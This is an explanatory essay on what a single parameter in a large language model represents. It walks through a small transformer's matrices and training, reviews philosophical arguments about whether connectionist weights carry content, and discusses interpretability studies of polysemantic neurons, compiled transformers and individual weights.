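# What a parameter in a large language model represents

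## What a parameter is and where it sits in a language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each chunk of text in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. It produces whole answers by repeatedly choosing a chunk, adding it to the text and running again. The people who build the model write a long arithmetic formula with blanks in it, rather than rules of grammar or lists of facts, and a training procedure fills the blanks with numbers called parameters. The first transformer (the design behind most current language models) had 65 million parameters in 2017, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, according to the University of New Mexico (2026). Kimi K3, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

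Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute, would like to read a network's parameters the way a programmer reads source code. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call this an ambitious hope. The reason they give for starting with the parameters is that most of them describe the direct effect of one part of the network on another, for every text at once. Whether the hope is reasonable depends on whether a parameter represents anything, which depends first on where it sits in the network.

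### From a fitted line to a layer

One of the simplest models with parameters is a straight line, y = mx + b. *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) uses the example of predicting a house's price, y, from its floor area, x. Fitting the line to past sales sets the two parameters, the slope m and the intercept b. The slope is the price of one more square foot. Even in this small model, the intercept is harder to interpret, because taken literally it is the price of a house with no floor area. It is included because it lets the line fit the sales better.

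An artificial neuron extends the line in two ways. It has many inputs, each with its own slope, and it passes the result through a nonlinear function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The multipliers w are weights and the added constant b is a bias. A common choice for f is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Neural Networks I*, a set of lecture notes from Boston University, gives the example of a neuron with inputs 2 and 0, weights −3 and 1, and bias 7. The sum is −6 + 0 + 7 = 1, so ReLU outputs 1. If the first input is 3 instead, the sum is −2 and the output is 0. The second weight has no effect in either case because its input is zero. Without a nonlinear f, any stack of such units would reduce to a single linear formula.

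A layer is a row of neurons that share the same inputs. With n inputs and m neurons there are n × m weights, and the convenient way to write them is as a grid, a matrix W, with one row for each input and one column for each neuron. The whole layer is then f(xW + b), where x is the list of inputs and b the list of biases. Entry (i, j) of the matrix is the weight that multiplies input i on its way to neuron j. (Many texts turn the grid on its side, which swaps the two indices and changes nothing else.)

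### One token's path through a transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson trained a small transformer to find out which of its internal connections help its predictions and which harm them. It has one layer, compared with 96 in GPT-3. Its vocabulary holds 4,096 tokens, which are chunks of text, and it can process up to 1,024 tokens at a time. It can finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE by giving a high score to the token "E" after the token "IN". Computing that score from "IN" involves every matrix in the model, but only one row of the first and one column of the last.

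The route starts in the embedding matrix, which has 4,096 rows, one per token, and 256 columns. The program picks out the row for "IN", and those 256 numbers become the token's starting vector. It then adds a second vector of 256 numbers, which encodes the token's position in the text. In the small transformer, these position numbers come from a fixed table of sines and cosines, so they are not learned in training and are not parameters. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) also describes models that learn their position vectors. Learning them here would have added 1,024 × 256 = 262,144 parameters.

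The sum is the first state of the token's residual stream. Each token has its own stream, a vector of constant width from which every later part of the network takes its input and to which it adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this picture standard. At any point, the stream is the starting vector plus everything the network has added so far, and it does no computing of its own.

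Attention comes next, and it is the only step in which information passes from one token's stream to another's. The small transformer has four attention heads, each of which works in 64 dimensions and has four matrices of its own. In the notation of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), these are the query, key and value matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, each of 256 rows and 64 columns here, and the output matrix W_O, of 64 rows and 256 columns. For the token "IN", a head does the following:

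1. It multiplies the stream vector of "IN" by W_Q, which gives a query of 64 numbers.
2. It multiplies the stream vectors of "IN" and of every earlier token by W_K and by W_V, which gives each of them a key and a value, also of 64 numbers.
3. It scores each of those tokens by the dot product of its key with the query (multiply matching entries, add up the products), divided by √64 = 8.
4. It turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, by means of a function with the name softmax, and adds up the values in those proportions.
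5. It multiplies the result by W_O, which brings it back to 256 numbers, and adds these to the stream of "IN".

The query and key matrices determine which tokens the information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what that information is. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two jobs are separable and that the heads in a layer work independently, each adding its own result to the residual stream.

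The stream of "IN" now carries some information about the letters before it. It goes into the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward layer), which contains the model's neurons. A matrix of 256 rows and 1,024 columns turns the stream vector into 1,024 sums, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and a second matrix of 1,024 rows and 256 columns turns the result into 256 numbers to add to the stream. Each neuron therefore has 256 incoming weights and 256 outgoing weights. The MLP applies the same weights to each position in the text separately.

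The unembedding matrix comes last and has 256 rows and a column for each of the 4,096 tokens. Multiplying the final stream vector by this matrix gives 4,096 scores, called logits, which a softmax turns into probabilities. The logit for "E" is the dot product of the final stream vector and the column for "E". Because the stream vector is a sum, the logit is also a sum, with one contribution directly from the embedding and position of "IN", one from attention, and one from the MLP.

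The small transformer has no other parameters.

| Part | Matrices | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | one of 4,096 × 256 | 1,048,576 |
| Attention | for each of 4 heads, three of 256 × 64 and one of 64 × 256 | 262,144 |
| MLP | one of 256 × 1,024 and one of 1,024 × 256 | 524,288 |
| Unembedding | one of 256 × 4,096 | 1,048,576 |
| Total | | 2,883,584 |

The two vocabulary matrices hold 2,097,152 parameters, nearly three quarters of the total. Many models use one matrix, transposed, for both ends, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as the more common practice. Such a large share is typical of a tiny model. If the width is d, the attention matrices in each layer hold 4d² parameters and the MLP, with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, holds 8d², for a total of 12d² per layer. The vocabulary matrices grow only in proportion to d. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288 and 96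 layers, so its layers hold 12 × 12,288² × 96, or about 174 billion, of its 175 billion parameters. *How does GPT-3 spend its 175B parameters* puts the share of the embeddings at about 30% in the smallest GPT-3 model and under 1% in the largest, with the rest split two to one between MLP and attention, as in the small transformer.

The table doesn't include biases or layer normalization parameters because Turner and colleagues left them out of their design. In Jurafsky and Martin's version, the MLP adds a bias to each neuron's sum and another to each number it sends back to the stream. Layer normalization keeps the numbers in a range where training works well. It subtracts the mean of a stream vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. This usually happens before attention, before the MLP and once more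 at the end. Including both kinds of parameter would have added 2,816 parameters to the small transformer, an increase of about 0.1 per cent.

Leaving out biases and layer normalisation loses little generality. As Elhage and colleagues point out, a bias is equivalent to an ordinary weight on an extra input that always equals one, and the gains and offsets in layer normalisation can be merged into the neighbouring matrices. The division by the standard deviation can't be merged this way, because the standard deviation changes from one vector to the next. Omitting that division makes the small transformer easier to analyse than a commercial model.

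### Numbers that are not parameters

Running a model produces many numbers that are not in its matrices, called activations. For the token "IN" alone, these include the 256 entries of the stream, the queries, keys and values, the outputs of 1,024 neurons and the 4,096 logits. Activations change with the text, while the 2,883,584 parameters stay the same. Sanderson and Sun distinguish sharply between the weights, which are set in training, and the data flowing through them. The shares that a head computes in step 4 are often called "attention weights", but they are activations, because the model computes them anew for every text.

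A model's "active parameters" are the ones it uses to process a given token. The term applies to mixture-of-experts models, which have many alternative MLPs, called experts, in each layer and send each token through only a few. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 experts, so about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active for any one token. The inactive ones are still parameters. Their values were also set by training, and the model can use them for other tokens.

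*What are LLM parameters?*, an IBM explainer by Belcic and Stryker, lists temperature and the number of layers as parameters. These are settings that people choose, and they are usually called hyperparameters. Belcic and Stryker use that term too, and it is useful to keep the two apart. Temperature is a constant, T, by which the program divides every logit before the final softmax. Raising T evens out the probabilities, and lowering it concentrates them on the top few tokens. A user can change T between questions without changing the model's matrices. The width of 256 and the four heads are also hyperparameters. They fix the number of parameters but not their values.

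### How training fills in the numbers

Turner and colleagues drew the starting weights at random from a bell curve centered on zero. Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Spreading the probability evenly over 4,096 tokens would give a loss of ln 4,096, or about 8.32. The untrained transformer began slightly worse, at 8.93.

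Gradient descent lowers the loss by calculating, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. It then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Boston University's notes work through this by hand for a network with one input, one ReLU neuron and one output. The network has four parameters, a weight of 1 and a bias of 0.5 going into the neuron, and a weight of −2 and a bias of 1 coming out. For an input of 1, the network outputs −2 instead of the correct 0, and the loss (here half the squared error) is 2. The slopes are 4, 4, −3 and −2. Moving each parameter against its slope, by 0.05 times the slope's size, gives 0.8, 0.3, −1.85 and 1.1. The output is now −0.935 and the loss 0.437. For large networks, backpropagation finds all the slopes in one backward sweep, using a small multiple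 of the computation needed to run the network once.

The small transformer went through 11,933 such steps, using a refined variant of the method, over about 98 million tokens of text. Its loss ended near 3.33, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about one in 28, compared with one in 4,096 for blind guessing. No person or line of code assigned a particular weight to spelling or chemistry at any step. The rule for changing a weight contains its present value, the slope of the loss and the size of the step, so if a weight has come to stand for something, that is a by-product of reducing the loss.

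What entry (17, 203) does depends on which matrix it is in. In the embedding matrix, it is the 203rd coordinate of the starting vector of token 17. In the first MLP matrix, it multiplies coordinate 17 of the stream on its way into neuron 203, and in the second, it sets how much neuron 17 adds to coordinate 203. In the unembedding matrix, it multiplies coordinate 17 on its way to the logit of token 203. A single head's query matrix has only 64 columns, so it has no such entry, but programmers commonly store the four heads' matrices side by side, and the combined matrix has one in the fourth head's part. (Such storage choices are probably why IBM can picture GPT-3 as 577 spreadsheets while Sanderson and Sun count just under 28,000 matrices.) These descriptions specify exactly where the entry is in the model's computation, but they don't explain what, if anything, a value of 0.04 there would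 stand for.

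## What it would take for a number to represent something

In the house-price example, the slope stands for the price of one more square foot of floor. People who write about neural networks often use "represent" more loosely. They may mean that a weight affects the output, that it holds a trace of the training data, or that it is about something in the world. Devices much simpler than a language model can have one of these properties without the others.

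### Causal role, stored information and content

A number has a causal role in an output if changing only that number changes the output. The role can vary with the input, as with the weight that happened to multiply a zero in the Boston University neuron.

A number stores information about the training data if knowing its value would help someone guess what the data were, even if nothing in the system uses that information.

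Philosophers call what a representation is about its content. A number has content if a system uses it as a stand-in for something else, which means the number can be wrong. For example, a thermometer above a radiator may read 30°C in a room at 20°C. The reading is accurate for the air above the radiator, but it is wrong if the heating system uses it as the temperature of the room.

A number can pass one of these tests without passing the others. For example, a thermostat's setting of 20°C has a causal role, since turning it up makes the boiler run longer. But it carries no information about how warm the room is, because it stays at 20 whether the room is cold or hot. It also can't be wrong about the room's temperature, because it is a target. If the room is at 15°C, the fault lies with the heating. The reading from the thermostat's sensor passes all three tests. A second thermometer on the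 wall, not connected to the boiler, carries the same information but has no causal role in the heating.

Regression coefficients can fail in another way. Suppose the slope fitted to past sales is $200 per square foot. It affects every prediction, carries information about the sales, and can be wrong, for instance if prices have risen since. Now suppose the spreadsheet lists floor area twice, in square feet and in square metres, with a coefficient for each column. A square metre is about 10.76 square feet, so coefficients of 200 and 0, of 100 and 1,076, or of −100 and 3,229 all give the same predictions. Each coefficient has a causal role, because changing it alone changes the predictions. But the sales determine only the combination, so a coefficient of 100 does not give the price of anything on its own.

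Together, the weights of a language model obviously affect its output and carry information about its training text. It is much less obvious that they have content, or that any of these claims is true of a single weight.

### Two networks and seventeen sentences

Philosophers argued about this over far smaller networks. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, asked whether connectionism, the program of modelling the mind with neural networks, leaves room for beliefs. Their argument has four steps:

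1. Everyday psychology treats a belief as a separate state with a content. A person can gain or lose one belief at a time, and one belief can cause an action while another lies idle.
2. In some networks, the information is spread over the weights and biases in such a way that no part encodes one proposition.
3. In such a network, therefore, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one particular proposition helped to cause an output.
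4. If networks of this kind are the best account of human memory, nothing in the mind fits the everyday idea of a belief, and beliefs do not exist.

Ramsey and colleagues call the view in step 1 propositional modularity. In their example, Inspector Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying. Clouseau knows that the hotel where the butler claims to have stayed is closed and that the butler's train no longer runs. According to everyday psychology, there is a fact about which of these beliefs led to his conclusion, even if both did. Step 4 is conditional, and Ramsey and colleagues do not argue that human memory works this way. Steps 2 and 3 concern weights, and they would matter even if step 4 failed.

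To illustrate step 2, they trained a network, Network A, to tell ten true sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", from six false ones, such as "Cats have gills". Each sentence went in as a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the attribute. The 16 input units fed four hidden units (neurons between the input and the output), which fed one output unit. The network had 68 weights, plus biases. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

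Network B had the same design and was trained in the same way, but with one more true sentence, "Fish have eggs". The differences between the two networks were "many and widespread", whereas adding a sentence to a database only adds an entry. Ramsey and colleagues could find no part of Network B that corresponded to the new sentence.

In the published input codes, two units are on for all 16 of the original sentences, and every other unit that those sentences use is on for at least five of them. In Network B, however, "Fish have eggs" turns on two input units that no other sentence uses, so eight weights affect that sentence alone. With suitable values for those eight, the network would treat "Fish have eggs" as it treats "Fish have legs" and classify it as false, while its other 16 answers stayed the same. This is an accident of the coding, and the eight weights are more like a switch for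 the sentence than a record of it, since the answer also depends on weights that every sentence about fish uses. Still, it shows that widespread differences are not enough to conclude that nothing in a network is separable.

Ramsey and colleagues also point out that any number of networks, each with different weights, could learn to classify "Dogs have fur" as true. They argue that these networks would share no feature of their units and weights that could appear in a scientific law about believing that dogs have fur.

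### Superpositional storage

Information can be spread across many storage locations without sharing them with other information. A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, but each piece belongs only to that sentence, so a programmer who knew the addresses could erase the sentence and leave others intact. In Network A, by contrast, the same weights are used for many sentences.

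*Distributed Representation*, a thesis by the philosopher Tim van Gelder, treats this sharing as the essence of distributed representation. Van Gelder defines it as superposition, in which a system represents several contents over the same space, so that one state of the system represents all of them at once. Storage in weights is superpositional, in this sense, if the same set of weights holds many items. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* quotes van Gelder's 1991 judgement that the definition covers "virtually all paradigm cases of distribution", and adds that some symbolic systems fit it too. (In interpretability, "superposition" usually means the packing of features into too few dimensions, which is a narrower idea.)

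Suppose a unit with two weights should output 3 for the input (1, 1) and 1 for the input (1, −1). Weights of 2 and 1 produce both outputs, since 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1. The first weight is half the sum of the two outputs, so it would still be 2 if the outputs were 4 and 0. That weight alone carries information about the two outputs together but does not determine either one.

Changing the answer from 3 to 5 without changing the other answer requires raising both weights by 1. So one item can change by itself, even though neither weight belongs to it. The item has its own direction of change, an equal rise in both weights. But if a unit like this one stores more items than it has weights, some items can't change without disturbing others.

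### Replies to the argument

The two-weight unit is relevant to the inference from step 2 to step 3, which Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, identifies as the weak point. Egan accepts that many networks have no separate part for each proposition, but argues that the representation of a proposition can still have a causal role, because a scattered structure can be a cause. Egan compares such a representation to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as one thing with one effect, although the molecules that make it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry.

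Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offer a counterexample. They take the argument to rest on the assumption that when the connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation encoded in them is active too. According to Egan, their model is a simple distributed network in which a single representation can be gained or lost on its own. This meets the requirement that beliefs be separable, but the requirement that one belief be active while another is idle is harder to meet. In the two-weight unit, both weights contribute to both answers, however easy it is to edit one. To remain an example of shared storage, a model that kept one item idle would have to do so without giving that item its own connections.

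Ramsey and colleagues considered whether a network might have a separate, undiscovered code for each proposition. They conceded that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but left it to their critics to show that one was likely. Whether step 2 holds is therefore partly an empirical question, to be answered by examining the inner workings of trained networks.

Another reply is that a stored belief is a disposition. On this view, Network A's belief that dogs have fur is its tendency to produce a certain pattern in its hidden units when given that sentence, much as a sugar cube is soluble even while dry. Ramsey and colleagues answer that the dispositions in such a network are inseparable, so none can act while another stays idle. Egan finds the demand for separable dispositions unfair, because theories that posit sentences in the head also treat most standing beliefs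 as dispositions, since they posit fewer stored sentences than beliefs. The dispositional view fits "Cats have legs" well, since Network A gives the right answer without having trained on it. If the view is correct, a single weight helps explain a stored fact without being about anything, roughly as a single chemical bond helps explain why sugar is soluble.

Andy Clark, a philosopher sympathetic to connectionism, rejected the assumption that it leads to the elimination of beliefs, a point Green highlights in a review of Clark's book *Associative Engines*. Clark replied partly that weights are the wrong place to look for what networks have in common. Networks with different weights may still group their inputs in the same way, and the grouping is visible in their activations. Some evidence supports this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laakso and Cottrell found strongly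 similar activation patterns in networks of different structure that had learned the same task. In *How do Connectionist Networks Compute?*, O'Brien and Opie (2005) trained 20 networks on Laakso and Cottrell's task, sorting light spectra into colours, and compared their weights pair by pair. The 190 correlations were scattered around zero.

The reply is a problem for anyone who hopes to find content in parameters, because it moves the content into the activations. Ramsey and colleagues also objected to putting beliefs there, because people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, whereas an activation pattern exists only while the network is processing the relevant input.

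Only two of these replies, the hidden code and the exception in Network B, challenge step 2. The others mostly accept that no single weight encodes a proposition, but deny that this counts against the existence of beliefs.

### Explicit and implicit knowledge

Some of the disagreement comes from assuming that every representation works like a written sentence. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, borrows a more graded scheme from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it can retrieve the rule from its code or database and apply it. At the other extreme, a system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour happens to match it. A network that tells cats from dogs may conform to both a rule about pointy ears and a rule about slitted pupils, and its answers alone may not show which rule, if either, describes how it works.

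Tacit knowledge lies in between, and it is the relevant kind of implicit representation here. Nobody could read the rule off the system, but some structure inside it is a common cause of all the answers the rule covers. Budding's example is a network that completes sentences about landmarks. If one internal structure causes every answer about the Eiffel Tower, changing it should change all of those answers but not those about the Brandenburg Gate. If the network has memorised each sentence separately, a change will affect only one of them.

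Davies also required that inputs of the same kind share some property that engages the common structure. He thought networks with distributed representations would fail this condition because, for example, the activation pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding relaxes the condition to require only that similar inputs have nearby vectors, as they do in language models. Budding cites experiments in which an edit to one fact mostly carried over to paraphrases, but calls this evidence preliminary. Even on the most favourable reading, the evidence is about a matrix in the MLP, which holds a great many parameters, rather than a single parameter.

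Whether something is explicit also depends on what is using it. Clapin (1999), in *What, exactly, is explicitness?*, made this point against O'Brien and Opie's earlier theory, which relies on a contrast between explicit activations and inexplicit weights. A program that prints out a matrix has explicit access to each weight, but the network itself only multiplies by the weights and never uses them as statements about anything.

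### Whether weights carry content or only produce it

A vehicle of content is the physical thing that carries the content, as ink on paper carries a sentence. William Ramsey argued in 1997 that weights are not vehicles of content. In a passage that O'Brien and Opie quote, he grants that some weights contribute more than others to particular processing, but finds no level of analysis at which a particular weight encodes a particular command. He concluded that nothing about how networks work requires us to treat weights as representations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Haybron replied in 2000 that even radically connectionist systems leave ample room for representations that explain behaviour.

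O'Brien and Opie tried to show what a weight could represent. Their theory is that something represents by structural resemblance, when relations among its parts mirror relations among the things it represents. On this view, the height of the mercury in a thermometer represents temperature because it varies with temperature. To test the theory, they trained small networks, each with three hidden units, on about 25 spectra each of red, green and blue. Each spectrum consisted of 61 numbers giving the light reflected at wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres in steps of 5. They then plotted the 61 weights going into each hidden unit.

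In the network O'Brien and Opie present as typical, the weights into the three hidden units traced curves much like the average red, green and blue spectra. This resemblance helps explain how the network works, because each hidden unit takes the dot product of its weights with the incoming spectrum and so acts as a filter for inputs of a matching shape. O'Brien and Opie conclude that the weights are vehicles of content, and that their content influences the processing.

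This is probably the best case for saying that weights have content, but it gives little support for saying that a single weight does. The profile of 61 numbers resembles red as a whole, and the weight at 650 nanometres is meaningful only because it is higher or lower than its neighbours. The weights were also unusually easy to interpret because each input was a known wavelength. A neuron in a transformer's MLP takes its input from the residual stream, whose coordinates have no such labels. Resemblance alone also does not explain error. If a profile had looked more like orange than red, it might be a wrong representation of red or a correct one of orange, and to decide which, we would need to know what the network uses the profile for.

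Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, defends the view that networks represent things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia describes the proposal, content belongs to the way activation patterns cluster together, rather than to the individual patterns or the units that produce them. The weights would then create the clusters but would not themselves be about anything.

Jacqueline Harding's 2023 criteria for representation in language models also concern activations. They require that a component's activations carry information about a property, that the model use this information in its task, and that the component be able to misrepresent the property. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) approaches the related question of when a system computes over representations in terms of the system's causal structure.

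Carrying such criteria over to parameters requires one adjustment. An activation can track something about the text being processed, such as whether the subject of the sentence is plural. A weight, being fixed, can't do that. Any information it carries is about the data that shaped it, and if it can be wrong, it must be wrong about something general, such as how often "E" follows "IN". With that change, the tests for a parameter, or for a group of parameters taken together, are these:

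- Causal role: changing the number, and nothing else, changes the output for at least some inputs.
- Stored information: knowing the number's value helps to work out what was in the training data.
- Content: the network uses the number as a stand-in for something in particular, so there is an answer to the question of what would make it wrong.

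## The strength of a connection between neurons

A parameter is usually described as the strength of a connection between neurons. *What are Weights?*, a glossary entry from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, defines weights as the numbers that determine how strongly artificial neurons are connected. Belcic and Stryker describe them as multipliers that set the strength of a signal passing from one layer of neurons to the next, and add that an input with a higher weight is more relevant to the output. In *LLMs contain a LOT of parameters. But what's a parameter?*, Heaven (2026) repeats a looser description of parameters as dials and levers, and compares a language model to a planet-size pinball machine with billions of paddles and bumpers.

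Describing a parameter as the strength of a connection between neurons is a good first answer, and for some networks it is sufficient. It assumes that each of the connected neurons has one meaning, that the influence between them is fixed, and that parameters connect neurons at all.

### Where the answer is enough

In the house-price model, "how strongly floor area affects the predicted price" fully describes the coefficient for floor area, as long as the spreadsheet doesn't list floor area twice. Both ends of the connection have names, and an extra square foot adds the same amount to every house's predicted price.

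A higher weight doesn't always mean a more relevant input. A coefficient of $200 per square foot is the same as about $2,153 per square metre, but changing the unit doesn't make floor area more important. Comparing two inputs by their weights therefore requires knowing how much each input varies. If they vary by the same amount, a weight of −3 has more influence than a weight of 1, because the sign only gives the direction of the effect.

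A transformer can be just as easy to read if someone builds it that way. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns human-readable code into the weights of a working transformer. In the main example, the code computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. The compiled network has a residual stream with 14 labeled dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the token's identity, its position and a constant 1. Another records whether the token is an x, and the last holds the running fraction.

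Given a start marker followed by x, a, c, x, the network works as follows:

1. The MLP writes a 1 into the "is this an x?" dimension at both x's.
2. An attention head averages those marks over the tokens up to and including the present one.
3. The head writes the averages, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, into the last dimension.

The weights leading from the token's identity through the MLP set the mark, and the head's value and output weights carry the marks into the fraction. The compiler assigned these functions, so nobody has to discover them. Lindner and colleagues built such networks so that researchers could try their interpretability tools on models they already understand. The team regards success on these models as a minimum requirement for a tool.

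The labels depend on every variable in the program having its own dimensions throughout the network. Lindner and colleagues also compressed their compiled models into narrower residual streams, freezing the compiled weights and training only one extra matrix to translate between the wide stream and the narrow one. The x-counting model did its task about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A model that sorted numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but the outputs of its layers no longer matched the original's. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was around 0.8. The original had used a separate dimension for each position a number might move to, while the compressed version seems to have used a single dimension whose value gave the position. The compiled weights had not changed, but the compiler's labels no longer described exactly what the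 network was doing with them.

### Neurons with several meanings

The neurons in a trained network have no labels, so researchers have to work out what each one responds to. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this for many neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some respond to a curved edge at a particular angle and take much of their input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. Because InceptionV1 applies each neuron at every place in the image, the connection between two of these neurons is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position.

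For two detectors that prefer the same angle, the large positive weights in the grid trace out the curve itself. For detectors of opposite angles, the weights along the curve are negative. Olah and colleagues then set the weights by hand, following this understanding, and the result behaved much like the trained detectors. This is good evidence that the connection account can be true of learned weights as well as compiled ones. A positive weight at some point in the grid means that a short piece of curve there counts in favour of a longer curve. (Strictly, the numbers in the grid are products of two layers of weights, and they leave out a ReLU that sits between the layers.)

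Other neurons in the same network are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One of them, unit 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. To check whether it was detecting some subtle property that all three share, Olah and colleagues used feature visualization, which adjusts an image until a neuron responds to it as strongly as possible. The images contained whiskered cat faces, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common shape.

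If a weight of 0.8 leads out of a neuron with several meanings, it is hard to say what is connected to what. Olah and colleagues point out that when a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, there are in effect 25 connections between them, all sharing one weight. A value that suits cat faces may be wrong for car fronts, in which case other weights have to compensate.

InceptionV1 also has a neuron that detects cars and, as far as Olah and colleagues could tell, nothing else. It responds to wheels low in its field of view and windows higher up. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect other things, especially dogs. Some of the car neuron's outgoing weights therefore make dog detectors respond more strongly when a car is present, even though the network doesn't take cars as a sign of dogs. Olah and colleagues think this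 saves neurons, and that it does little harm because later layers can still recover the dog signal as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

### An influence that depends on the other inputs

Uncertainty about what the ends mean is only part of the difficulty. Take a neuron with two inputs, a and b, whose meanings are perfectly clear. It computes ReLU(2a + 3b − 4), and its outgoing weight is 5. The influence of a on the output is easy to calculate for different values of b:

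| Value of b | Output when a = 0 | Output when a = 1 | Effect of switching a on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

When b is 0, the sum inside the ReLU rises from −4 to −2, and the ReLU turns both into zero. When b is 1, the sum rises from −1 to 1, and the ReLU removes the half of the increase that is below zero. The effect equals 2 × 5, the product of the two weights along the route, only in the last row. Belcic and Stryker mention that a signal has to reach a threshold before it can go any further, which is why the effect of a single input here depends on b.

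Suppose a neuron has a weight of 2 on input a, a weight of 3 on input b, and a bias of −4. If each input can only be 0 or 1, the neuron responds only when both are 1. If the bias were −1 instead, it would respond when at least one input is 1. The same weight of 2 on a would then help compute an "or" rather than an "and".

Averaging over the network's typical inputs would still give a single number for the influence. If b is 1 in one text out of a hundred and 0 in the rest, switching a on raises the output by 0.05 on average. That makes the connection look weak, although the neuron can't respond without it in the texts where b is 1. The average also depends on the texts, so if b were 1 more often, the measured strength would rise without any change to the network.

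In a transformer, the effect of a value weight also depends on the share of attention each token receives, which changes from text to text. In models with layer normalization, the effect of anything in the residual stream depends on the spread of the whole vector, because the network divides the vector by that spread.

Perhaps the useful question about a weight is when it matters. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied this in the MLPs of four small language models. They set one weight at a time to zero and noted where in a body of text the predictions changed. Another language model then wrote a short rule describing those places. For example, one weight in a model trained on simple stories mattered mostly around words such as "called" and "shouted". A rule passed if it applied to no more than half of the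 text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least three quarters of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most a quarter. The strictest version of the test averaged the results over ten stretches of text that had not been used to write the rule.

Two of the models were sparse: training had forced about 98 or 99 per cent of their weights to zero. Of the remaining weights, 15 per cent passed in one sparse model and 9.6 per cent in the other, compared with 1.5 per cent and 0.4 per cent in the ordinary, dense models. Part of the gap is probably because single weights in the dense models rarely had much effect, which leaves little for a rule to describe. Still, dense models are the kind that people use, and for nearly all the weights sampled from them, the method found no short and reliable account of when they matter. Even a rule that passes describes only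 when a weight has an effect, not what the effect is.

### Parameters that join no pair of neurons

InceptionV1 fits the picture of neurons wired to neurons better than a transformer does. In the small transformer that finished the word ACETYLCHOLINE, only the MLP's weights, about 18 per cent of the parameters, connect to neurons. Each joins a neuron to a coordinate of the residual stream, which is a running total and not a neuron. In GPT-3, a larger model, a neuron directly influences a neuron in a later layer through all 12,288 coordinates, and the strength of that influence is a sum of 12,288 products of weights.

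The idea of a parameter as a connection strength fits query and key weights worst. Suppose an attention head works in a single dimension and takes in one number from each token's stream, x from the present token and y from an earlier one. If the query weight is 2 and the key weight is 3, the score for the earlier token is 2x × 3y = 6xy. Weights of 1 and 6 would give the same score for every text, and so would −2 and −3. If the key weight were 0, the query weight could take any value without changing the score. The two weights affect the score only through their product, which is why Elhage and colleagues treat the query and key matrices as one object.

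A head in the small transformer works in 64 dimensions, so each entry of its combined matrix is a sum of 64 products, each of a query weight and a key weight. A single query weight contributes to 256 entries and is multiplied by a different key weight in each. Tracr's compiler first works out the combined matrix that the program requires, and splits it into queries and keys only in its last step. So even in a network where every variable has a label, the combined matrix performs the function, and the individual query weight depends on how the compiler split that matrix.

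The score sets how much of another signal gets through, rather than passing along a signal itself. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so that each receives half of the head's attention, and their values are 4 and 0. The head's result is 2. If a change to a query weight raises the first token's score by about 1.1, the shares become three quarters and one quarter, and the result rises to 3. If both values were 4, the same change would leave the result at 4.

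Larger query and key weights also do not necessarily have more influence. Tracr multiplies its attention scores by 100 so that a head divides its attention almost equally among the tokens the program selects and gives almost none to the rest. Doubling the multiplier to 200 would barely change these shares.

An embedding entry has no neuron at either end, because it goes straight into the stream as a coordinate. A normalization gain only rescales a single coordinate. If the small transformer had such gains before its MLP, a gain of 1.5 on coordinate 17 would have the same effect as multiplying the weight from that coordinate to each of the 1,024 neurons by 1.5.

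### True of the arithmetic

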